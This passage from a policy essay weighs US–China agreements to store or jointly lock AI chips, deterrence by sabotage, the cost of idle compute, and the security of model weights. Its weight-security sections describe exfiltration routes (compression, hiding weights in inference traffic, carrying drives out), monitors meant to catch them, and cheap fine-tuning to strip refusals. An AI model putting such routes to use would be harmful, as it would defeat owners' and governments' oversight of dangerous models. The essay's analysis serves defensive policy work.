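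A joint cluster could be better protected against seizure than Eurodif was. If the chips needed fresh licences from both owners every few days, they would soon stop working for a host that seized them. The host would then have to defeat the locks, and both owners would have a strong reason to stop it. The locks would offer much less protection if the host were working with one of the owners, because the two would only have to get around the other owner's key.

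The owners could limit the danger by starting with a small pilot. A cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents would have only about 7% of the computing power of Meta's Prometheus site, so whoever seized it would gain very little. The pilot could show whether American and Chinese officials can agree on projects, manage keys and settle disputes. But a cluster that small would barely restrain either government. Both could still train whatever they liked in their own data centres unless they moved most of their large clusters into joint ownership.

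### Striking for other reasons

Plan A gives each government a way to cripple the other's economy, and governments might use it for purposes that have nothing to do with AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an online critique of the plan, imagines that China depends less on AI chips than the United States. China might then provoke the destruction of everyone's data centres because the United States would suffer more. China might also worry that an unstable American president would strike on a whim.

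This seems to conflict with the figures above, in which mutual destruction restores America's lead in compute, but both could be true. China might lose ground in AI and still come out ahead overall if its factories, power stations and shipyards could manage without AI better than the American economy could. The result would depend on how far each country had reorganised its economy around AI and on whether the robots and chip factories were destroyed too. Neither government could know the result in advance, which gives each reason to be cautious but also to fear that the other expects to gain.

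According to the critique, the comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect it. No such signal marks the start of an intelligence explosion. The evidence would probably be a pattern of unusual training runs, and experts would disagree about what it meant. A government that wanted to strike for other reasons could claim to have seen a violation, and its rival would struggle to prove otherwise.

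Switching the chips off is less drastic than destroying them. If China suspected one American data centre, it could withhold messages from that site for a week while inspectors investigated. If the suspicion turned out to be false, the chips would still be intact. This makes the remote switches more useful than the missiles in everyday disputes, but also more tempting, because a government might well slow down a data centre over a trade dispute even if it would never bomb one for that reason.

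### Who decides what is allowed

The two governments would need to agree on what counts as a violation, and Plan A says surprisingly little about how they would do so. It gives an example from 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way to build AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method because nobody can test such a system fully before release, while Chinese regulators think it is fine. The US president calls Xi Jinping, the two leaders bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, practices are banned when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider them unsafe.

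*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half an agreement. Treaties normally narrow what the parties can fight about and give them a procedure for settling the rest, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Plan A gives the parties information and a means of destruction, and the only step in between is a telephone call. The paper doubts that a dispute procedure would be easy to add, because two parties have nobody to break a tie and neither Washington nor Beijing would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

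One of the plan's authors replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author argued that even without a better procedure, open research and mutual vulnerability would significantly improve on the present, in which governments also settle such matters by bargaining but with much less information.

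The reply is fair about openness but less convincing about vulnerability. Today, if a telephone call between the two presidents fails to settle a dispute, their data centres keep running. Under Plan A, both would know that they could then lose much of their economies. That might make them more willing to compromise, as intended, or it might make every dispute about a training method resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which is the critique's objection. A written list of responses would help, starting with an inspection, followed by a temporary halt at one site, with destruction reserved for a refusal to stop.

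The governments would also have to carry out whatever they agreed. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A implicitly assumes the United States can direct industry as China does and that China is as open to audits as the United States. Outside evaluators can tell an agency what is happening in a data centre, but they can't give the agency the legal authority to order a company to move its chips to Mongolia.

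Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. That would give Washington time to create the legal powers that Friedman says it lacks, and would test the monitoring before anyone had to put a data centre within a rival's reach.

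## The case against agreed limits on readiness

Critics reject the assumption behind all these measures, that Washington and Beijing would both benefit from an agreement. Some expect China to cheat, some think governments can restrain each other without a deal, and others doubt that controlling chips will matter for much longer. The measures would also be expensive, because they would take working chips out of use.

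### Surrendering a lead to a rival that cheats

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why China would welcome limits on AI. American courts enforce treaties, so American companies would more or less obey, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. China is also behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so it gains from any rule that slows everyone else down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control as precedents. They argue that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one", and they want the United States to act alone, by developing its own AI as fast as possible while denying China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise.

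David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, takes a similar view. In September 2026 he contrasted AI with the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). In June he had estimated the American lead at only six to nine months, so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

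How much the United States would lose depends on how long China could cheat unnoticed. Suppose the United States has 80 units of compute and China has 8, the shares in Forethought's account of Plan A, and both put nine-tenths in storage. The United States then has 8 units running and China has 0.8. If China secretly reconnected all its stored chips, it would also have 8. It would stay level until the Americans noticed and reconnected their own chips, which would take another 40 days in the hypothetical case used earlier. Cheating would erase a tenfold advantage for a while, but China would need a secret stock of chips to have more running than the United States. The American lead would be in more danger under a complete pause in training, because any secret Chinese training would then narrow the gap.

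Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so the Versailles example supports a slightly different worry. Expiring licences are meant for that situation, but they can help only until the owner breaks the lock.

Dodge and Hochberg also claim that computing time, weights, talent and electricity can't be inspected or capped. (According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article and the authors edited it.) The claim is too sweeping for compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure a site's power. The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg favor are also hard to enforce. They describe at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted Nvidia chips through cloud services, and an alleged scheme to divert such chips through Singapore. But the controls don't need China's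 consent, and even leaky ones slow China more than the United States.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that AI is hard to count, but see this as a reason to avoid a race. If neither government can judge the other's strength, both might enter a war expecting to win. The United States might also lose the race, or win it and lose control of the resulting system. They say that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

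Sacks says China has already rejected a slowdown. Public statements from China don't show whether he is right. According to the Associated Press, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington called for more dialogue on AI, while an account linked to Chinese state media said the United States should first show that its safety rules work on its own companies. Neither offered to let in American inspectors or give Washington a key.

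Sacks doesn't oppose every slowdown. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for one, he told them to "go ahead" on their own, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. But if every month counts, the United States would also lose time by slowing down voluntarily, while China would give up nothing. An agreement would at least require China to slow down as well.

### Deterrence without shared custody

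A government that distrusts treaties could instead threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. States couldn't rely on each other's promises, so they would watch their rivals' projects and sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. Since every government would expect this, each would have less reason to make such a bid.

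Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as the last resort. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states already have the means to do this, because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence, so it works even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Unlike mutually assured compute destruction, it doesn't require anyone to move their chips abroad.

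The hard part is recognising when a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research on their successors. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear line. A company could begin intelligence recursion, however, without its data centres looking any different from outside.

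A more concrete red line would be easier to check but might not cover the danger. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a company with a better method could start such an explosion while staying under a limit on the chips used in one project.

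AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and respond too late. Counting chips wouldn't reliably prevent either mistake, since progress also comes from better algorithms and may happen in sudden bursts across many laboratories. Spying could fill some of the gaps, but spies could also steal the research they were sent to monitor, which would make both governments more secretive. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether the threats are credible.

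Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. They add that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time for warnings and limited sabotage. This is a good answer for a rival that knows what it is doing and wants to avoid retaliation, but it is weaker against the problem of false alarms. Everyone can see a power grid fail, but an outside government may have to guess what a cluster is doing.

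Companies could also protect themselves better. If they became very hard to sabotage through cyberattacks, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask states not to harden their projects in ways a rival could see as a serious escalation, so even MAIM relies on some restraint.

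MAIM's supporters don't reject shared controls. Hendrycks and Khoja say its simplest forms need no treaty, but more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues think inspections and joint off-switches would help. Physical separation would make a violation at a declared cluster easier to recognise, since a broken seal or a truckload of cables is much clearer evidence than a change in how a company does research. MAIM is therefore more useful as a description of what governments might do without an agreement than as a reason to refuse one.

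### Compute as a weakening point of control

Limits on readiness would achieve little if dangerous AI no longer needed many chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons why the United States can't rely on chips as a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get around export controls. Developers get more out of each chip, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built a competitive model with limited hardware. And countries increasingly compete over how widely people use AI, often through smaller models that don't need the best chips.

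Chatham House is discussing export controls, but smuggling and efficiency gains would also weaken agreed limits. A party could build a covert stock from smuggled chips. Efficiency gains gradually undermine any fixed rule about how many chips stay in storage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 25 months, a party that stored 90% of its chips could do as much with the other 10% as it could originally do with all of them. The stored chips would become more useful at the same rate, so the party would also gain more from taking them back.

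The third reason has less bearing on readiness, because a huge cluster would be just as dangerous even if a country got rich from small models.

Prices suggest that the best chips still matter a lot. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $3 million on China's grey market, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which relays South China Morning Post interviews with three resellers. The Chinese price has risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 22 million. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if better algorithms were a good substitute. But the same prices strongly encourage smuggling, and some servers evidently still get through.

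Chatham House recommends several layers of control, including limits on the compute available for training, restrictions on who can use powerful models and how much, and checks on cloud customers. Separation or joint custody could be one of those layers, but it would be a poor substitute for the full set.

### What idle chips cost

Rental prices give a rough idea of what an owner loses by leaving chips in storage. SpaceX is looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips, whose lease Anthropic reportedly won't renew, and is offering them at around $5 per chip per hour, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Suppose an agreement kept 30% of such a cluster idle for a year, which has 8,760 hours:

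50,000 × 0.30 × 8,760 × $5 = $657 million.

Other prices give somewhat different results. Sen also reports an average H200 transaction price of $6.53 from the price tracker Ornn. The cloud company Nebius lists the H200 at $5.40 and the older H100 at $4.50 in its *AI Cloud pricing*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for the H100 and a transaction price of $2.74. The table applies these prices to the SpaceX cluster and to Meta's Prometheus site, treating each of Prometheus' 760,000 H100-equivalents as an H100.

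| Cluster | Price per chip-hour | Yearly cost of idling 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H200s | $5.00 (SpaceX offer) | $657 million |
| 50,000 H200s | $5.40 (Nebius list price) | $710 million |
| 50,000 H200s | $6.53 (Ornn transaction price) | $858 million |
| 760,000 H100-equivalents | $2.74 (transaction price) | $5.5 billion |
| 760,000 H100-equivalents | $3.53 (median advertised price) | $7.1 billion |
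| 760,000 H100-equivalents | $4.50 (Nebius list price) | $9.0 billion |

These figures assume that the owner could otherwise rent out every chip all year. If customers would have used the chips only 80% of the time, the $657 million falls to $526 million. Switching off 15,000 chips saves only about $14 million a year in electricity, at 1.3 kilowatts per chip and an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour.

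Rents also change quickly. H200 rents rose by 160% between January and the autumn of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so the same calculation in January would have given less than half the cost. A worldwide limit would push rents up by making chips scarcer, and owners would recover some of their losses by charging customers more for the chips they could still rent out.

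Locks would avoid most of this cost, but a government proposing storage would have to persuade companies to give up hundreds of millions of dollars a year or compensate them for the loss.

### Chips that people need every day

Rent also leaves out the harm to people who depend on the chips, which has no equivalent when warheads are stored. A hospital that uses a model to help read scans needs chips running today, as does a firm that uses one to handle orders. An agreement could exempt enough chips for current users, but demand may grow, and an emergency could require far more chips than usual.

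Cyber defence is the clearest example. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including one that was 27 years old. The next month, Sacks said the United States needed to scan its code and patch such flaws before other countries' models could exploit them, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. If a defender had to wait 40 days for its chips, hospitals and power companies could remain exposed for that long.

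If an agreement exempted chips reserved for cyber defence, their owner could also use them for cyberattacks, because a model searches for a vulnerability in much the same way whether its user wants to fix it or exploit it. The agreement could require the owner to report each flaw to the software's maker, but the owner could keep the best ones secret. A rival would therefore have good reason to distrust such a reserve.

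### Sparing the chips that serve users

Supporters of limits can reply that an agreement needn't cover every chip. It could require storing or locking only the chips that companies use to develop new models, and exempt those that serve customers. If research took up 30% of the SpaceX cluster, the owner would still lose about $657 million a year in potential rent, but hospitals and firms could keep using AI as before.

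Companies can now move chips between research and customer use as demand changes, but they would first have to keep the chips for each use separate. Suppose customer demand falls for eight hours each night, freeing 30% of the cluster's chips. The company could now use those chips for research, but under a strict division they would sit idle. The company would lose 10% of the cluster's chip-hours, worth another $219 million a year.

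The parties would also have to agree on what counts as research. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference, and so would an AI system that designs its own successor. If the rule exempted all inference, it could exempt the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. A better rule would count a company's own researchers, and any AI agents working for them, as research users. To enforce it, inspectors would need to know who was sending requests and why, which companies and their customers would be reluctant to reveal. AI Frontiers doubts that the United States or China could tell dangerous projects from consumer services accurately and in time.

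Even a perfect division would mainly limit the development of new models. The exempt 70% of the SpaceX cluster would be 35,000 chips, enough to run more than 2,000 copies of a trillion-weight model at 16 chips each. The owner could quickly switch those copies from serving customers to carrying out a cyberattack.

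## Whether copied model weights defeat the measures

All 2,000 copies in that example would come from one file of weights, and the owner could keep a duplicate of that file no matter what it handed over. Physical separation and joint custody therefore have to work against an owner that may still have its models.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Nuclear inspectors can compare a declared stock of warheads with the amount of plutonium or enriched uranium that a country's plants have produced. Each weapon uses some of this material, so a hidden weapon leaves a gap in the accounts, although the accounts are imperfect. Copying model weights leaves the original in place and uses up nothing that an inspector could count, so a company has nothing it can show to prove that it has no second copy.

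Ordinary work also creates many copies. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training in case a run fails, and load a full set onto each group of chips that serves customers. In July 2026 the cloud company Hyperstack set up Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on four servers. According to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), every server needed all the weights on its own disk, so running one instance of the model required four copies. A company with millions of customers would have to track copies on many more disks.

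### How long a copy takes to leave

A trillion weights at one byte each fill 1 terabyte. Sending them takes 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, but 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second, the limit proposed earlier for each rack.

The file's size depends on how precisely the owner chooses to store each weight. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* reports that a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight and 594 gigabytes at half a byte. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and both Hyperstack and the chipmaker AMD put its file at about 1.56 terabytes.

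| Model file | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 231 days |
| Trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 116 days |
| Trillion weights, about half a byte each | 594 gigabytes | 1.3 hours | 69 days |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours | 181 days |

The last column overstates the protection because the limit of 100 kilobytes per second applies to each rack. A site with 1,000 racks could send out 100 megabytes per second, enough to move a terabyte in under three hours. To protect weights, the limit has to apply to the total data leaving the building.

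It also needs a wide margin. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would cut a transfer from months to days. Those ratios assume two bytes per weight, so the one-byte file would shrink 8 to 50 times, and its transfer would take 2 to 15 days instead of 116. Their full tests used models of at most 7 billion weights, so the figures for a trillion weights are an extrapolation. They also recommend hidden marks in the weights, which would help an owner trace a stolen model but wouldn't stop anyone from running it.

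A site that serves the public can't block all outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a site that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day. An attacker who controlled its servers could hide a 1-terabyte model in those answers and extract it in about a day. As a defence, a separate trusted server would repeat some of the model's work with the same random settings and flag any words the model was unlikely to have chosen. Small differences between machines make a perfect match impossible, so an attacker could still hide a little data. In tests on a 30-billion-weight model, that amount was less than 0.5% of the traffic, so the same leak would take more than 200 days. Compressing the weights eightfold would cut that to about 25 days.

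Rinberg and colleagues hope to make leaks so slow that the model is out of date before a thief has copied all of it. That would be enough for a company protecting a trade secret, but it would reassure a government worried about misuse less, because a two-year-old model that can find flaws in a power grid's software is still dangerous if nobody has fixed them.

None of these defences stops someone from carrying out a copy on a drive. A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and the building's owner decides who gets searched at the door. Limits on outbound data protect the weights from thieves when the owner wants them protected, but a rival worried that the owner will copy the weights needs someone other than the owner to monitor both the network cables and the doors.

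### Training and running on 16 chips

Whoever has a copy still needs chips to run it, but not many. The 16 H100s that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored are a useful test case. Verda, a cloud company, gives an H100's top speed as 989.5 trillion operations a second with two-byte numbers. Suppose 16 of them reach half that speed on a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the estimated size of the largest runs in 2025:

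5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,000 years.

With one-byte numbers the chips are twice as fast, and the run takes about 1,000 years.

Whether the 16 chips can run the finished model depends on their memory. They have 1,280 gigabytes in all, enough for the 1-terabyte file plus 280 gigabytes for conversations in progress and other working data. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide*, which explains how to run Moonshot's first trillion-weight model with vLLM's software, lists 16 H800s as the smallest practical setup at one byte per weight. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The 16 chips could therefore run a stolen frontier model on the day it arrived, although training one on them would take millennia.

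A copy also gives its holder a head start on improving the model. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 chips complete 10^22 operations in about a week, enough for around 50 billion tokens of further training. That is probably enough to specialise the model or remove its refusals. The holder would have to train a small set of added weights, because adjusting all trillion takes several times more memory than running the model.

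The 16-chip limit also has a gap because it doesn't account for memory. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, doesn't fit on 16 H100s, and Hyperstack used 32. But according to Verda's figures, an H200 has the same speed as an H100 and 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H200s therefore count as 16 H100-equivalents but hold 2,256 gigabytes, more than enough for Kimi K3. An agreement meant to guard against copied models would need to limit memory as well as speed.

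### What separation still limits

How much harm one copy could do depends partly on how many people or agents it can serve at once. (An agent here is a model that carries out a long task by itself.) The measurements vary enormously with the hardware and the length of the text:

- In vLLM's sample test, 16 H200s handled 16 requests at a total of 339 tokens a second, or about 21 each. The test didn't try more than 16.
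- SemiAnalysis, a research company, found that H200s could run a later trillion-weight Kimi model for about 45 sessions at 23 tokens a second each. The figures imply a server of eight chips, with the weights at half a byte each.
- LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 24,000 tokens a second for each eight-chip server that writes answers, enough for about 1,000 such sessions. But this came from a cluster of 128 H200s, with short questions and answers.

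The SemiAnalysis test is the closest to what a small group could do. H100s are slower than H200s at this work, partly because they have less memory. When SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek R1, another large open model, each H200 produced 2.4 times as many tokens as each H100 at a moderate speed. By that ratio, 16 H100s do the work of about 7 H200s and could serve around 40 sessions at once, though the true number could easily be half or double that. This estimate assumes the half-byte version of the model, which needs about 640 gigabytes of memory according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*.

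Forty sessions would serve about 1,900 employees if each kept the model writing for 10 minutes of an eight-hour day and the requests were evenly spread. Agents need more capacity because they work continuously and keep much more text in memory. LMSYS puts the average input for agents at 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, against 8,000 in the SemiAnalysis test, so 16 chips might run only about ten agents, though each would still write roughly 1,000 words a minute, day and night.

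Larger stocks of H100s can hold more copies of the model, and the number of sessions grows in proportion:

| Chips | Copies of the model | Sessions at once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 250,000 |
| 760,000, as at Meta's Prometheus site | 47,500 | 1.9 million |

A party that has copied its model weights but put its chips in storage loses nearly all of this capacity, so it can't probe thousands of networks at once or run a large automated research programme. But if the harm requires only one good answer, such as the solution to a problem that has held up a weapons project, 16 chips may be as dangerous as 760,000. Physical separation and joint custody can limit the scale of misuse, but they can't reliably prevent small-scale misuse by anyone who has a copy of the weights and a few servers.

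The table treats all H100-equivalents as interchangeable, which understates the newest hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 8,117 tokens a second per chip for Nvidia's GB200, which comes in racks of 72 linked chips, and 70 for the H200, when each user receives 56 tokens a second. On that test, one rack matches more than 8,000 H200s. Hyperstack attributes part of the gap to older Nvidia chips lacking circuits for the compact number format in which Moonshot stores the weights. The gap would probably be smaller at a per-user speed that suited the H200 better. Even so, an agreement that could store only some chips should start with the newest racks, because a single hidden rack could matter far more than 72 older chips.

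### The SL5 standard

In 2024 the research institute RAND set out five levels of security for model weights. As Rinberg and colleagues summarise them, the first level stops amateurs and the third stops criminal groups and insiders. The draft SL5 standard, which contains the two-person rule discussed earlier, describes how a company might reach the fifth and highest level. The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

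Thiergart and colleagues would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", groups of machines on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy one building and run only software that the company had tested and signed. A hardware device would cap the data leaving the enclave, so extracting the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger amounts of data would travel on encrypted drives under guard.

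The draft leaves each company to set its own cap. At 1 gigabyte a day, for example, copying out a 1-terabyte model would take 1,000 days, or 20 to 125 days with the compression that Brown and colleagues expect. A gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens of text, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. The draft suggests saving capacity by discarding a model's written reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the result. It focuses mainly on companies whose models do research internally, since companies that sell access to the public have to let much more data out.

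The cap would also make it hard to train one model across several enclaves, because the updates sent between them would exceed it. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative, which is to carry the updates between buildings on drives once a day. The draft leaves open whether training could work that way, and whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

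Companies cannot adopt this protection immediately. The task force behind the draft wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, then activate it within six months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* still lists a roadmap and prototypes of new security measures as future work. A company that waited until it had trained a dangerous model would leave the weights exposed while it finished preparing.

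Like the two-person rule, the enclaves protect the owner but do not restrain it. They would restrain the owner only if a rival or a neutral body helped watch the exits and held one of the keys.

### Weights that open only inside approved chips

Encryption could make a copied file worthless without the key. In the kind of system that the SL5 draft calls for, the weights would be unreadable everywhere except inside approved chips:

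1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave the chips that trained them.
2. Before running the model, a chip proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer built into it, and shows which software it has loaded.
3. If the chip and software are on the approved list, the keyholders release the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in its own protected memory and encrypts anything sensitive before sending it out.

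A party could then copy the file as often as it liked, but 16 smuggled chips couldn't run it. If rival governments each held a share of the key, as in threshold secret sharing, neither could open the file alone. Copying would matter much less because the keys and the approved chips are harder to duplicate than the file.

Encrypted weights are still vulnerable because a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection around the processor and its memory, and encrypted links between chips. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that weights running on rented hardware are exposed to attacks on those links and memories. It proposes continually rearranging the weights in memory, which makes a stolen copy harder to reassemble but doesn't encrypt it. As noted earlier, commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

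The location of the data centres also makes theft harder to prevent. In a 2024 survey of the debate over exporting AI technology, the Carnegie Endowment describes the fear that physical access to a foreign data centre would help the host country steal weights, training data and algorithms. Carnegie notes that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and expects such operations to be easier in the agents' own country. Under Plan A, both the host and the nearby rival would have years to study the other side's chips.

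Encrypting the weights doesn't remove earlier unencrypted copies either. A company that trained its model on ordinary chips has had the weights in readable form from the start, so it can encrypt one copy in front of inspectors and keep another unencrypted.

### Proof of erasure

An owner might offer to delete its copies and prove it. A test called a proof of secure erasure shows that a device has overwritten its memory. In a simple version, the inspector fills the whole memory with random data, then asks the device to return randomly chosen pieces of it. A device that still holds other data won't have room for all the random data, so it will return some pieces incorrectly.

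Suppose the 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and their owner tries to keep the 1,000-gigabyte model there. That leaves only 280 gigabytes for the random data, so there is about a 22% chance that the chips still have the piece needed to answer any one question. The chance of answering ten correctly is 0.22^10, or roughly one in four million. A smaller hidden file would take more questions to detect.

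The owner could cheat by sending the random data to another computer and fetching each answer when the inspector asks for it. Most earlier designs therefore required isolating the device from all others during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) shows that the test also works if the connection to an outside helper is too slow for the device to fetch the answers in time.

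Even a perfect erasure test result covers only the devices tested, and only during the test. It can't show that an owner has given up a model, because the owner could keep a copy on a drive elsewhere. Proof of erasure is still useful when chips go into storage or change hands, because inspectors can confirm that the servers' disks no longer hold a model. It could also stop a departing host country from keeping what was on a particular machine.

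### Models that anyone can download

Custody is pointless for open-weight models because their developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. A day later, Hyperstack downloaded them to four servers in about 32 minutes and had the model answering questions 11 minutes after starting the software. The servers' 32 H100s cost $64 an hour at the company's rate for spare capacity. A party with working chips can therefore go from deciding to use such a model to running it in less than an hour.

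The usual reply is that closed models are more capable. In late September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave its top score, 58, to Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5. The open model Kimi K3 scored 44 on the same index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The index doesn't show how many months that 14-point gap represents. In June, Sacks estimated that America led China by six to nine months. This is a rough guide, since Kimi K3 is Chinese, but he was comparing countries rather than open and closed models.

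If the lag is about that long, keeping a closed model's weights in custody delays wide access to its abilities by six to nine months. That might be long enough to fix the software flaws the model can find, as Sacks hoped to do with Mythos Preview. But such a short delay is a weak reason to maintain a permanent system of enclaves and shared keys if anyone can then download a model with the same abilities for free. An agreement that relies on custody of weights would therefore also have to stop developers from publishing models above some level of ability.

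One country's law would not be enough to stop companies from releasing model weights. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that members of Congress from both parties had backed bills to stop American companies from releasing open-weight models, while Meta and major venture capital firms opposed controls on weights. Even if such a bill had passed, the Chinese company Moonshot could still have published Kimi K3. China would have to impose the same rule, and neither government could recall what its companies had already released.

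Once a model is public, controlling chips is the only way left to limit its use, because 16 chips in a private office will run a downloaded model as easily as a stolen one. This makes separation and joint custody more important against large-scale misuse.

### When custody of weights could work

Custody of weights is unlikely to work unless it begins before any copy leaves the training site. For a model that already exists, it is usually too late. Suppose a company finishes training in January, serves the model from 20 sites and joins an agreement in June. By then the weights have been on thousands of disks, and hundreds of employees may have had access. The other parties should assume that a copy exists outside custody and rely on control of the chips.

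If the company trained its next model inside an enclave from the first day, on chips that encrypted every saved version, readable weights would never exist anywhere else. Inspectors from the other side would have to be at the exits before training started, and both governments would need to hold shares of the key. The rules would have to cover backups, repairs and discarded drives as well as the main file. Scher and Thiergart regard keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre as a promising way to monitor a model's use, because monitoring works only if inspectors know about all of that use.

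If the model in the enclave was built from an older one that the company had already copied, the company could repeat the later stages of training on hidden chips. The enclave would then protect only those later stages, which might take far less computing to repeat than training from scratch. A party could also use the model's answers to train an imitation, which is why the SL5 draft treats both outputs and weights as needing protection. Imitations are usually worse than the original, but a large collection of answers from a dangerous model could still be valuable.

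Custody of weights would therefore work best for a small number of new models that have few users and are not sold to the public. A government might accept those limits for a system that automates AI research or designs pathogens. It could hardly impose them on the models that hospitals and businesses use every day, because those models have to run in many places and send out a lot of text.

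## Whether separation and custody can be verified

Nobody can prove that no copy of a model's weights exists, so an agreement between rivals has to control the chips instead. A government that puts most of its chips in storage will want to know that its rival has done the same. Its inspectors would have to check that all the declared chips are present, that they remain apart or under joint keys, and that the rival has no significant covert stock.

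Inspectors can count declared chips and monitor them. Ruling out a secret stockpile is much harder, because no owner will show inspectors a site whose existence it denies.

### Counting the declared chips

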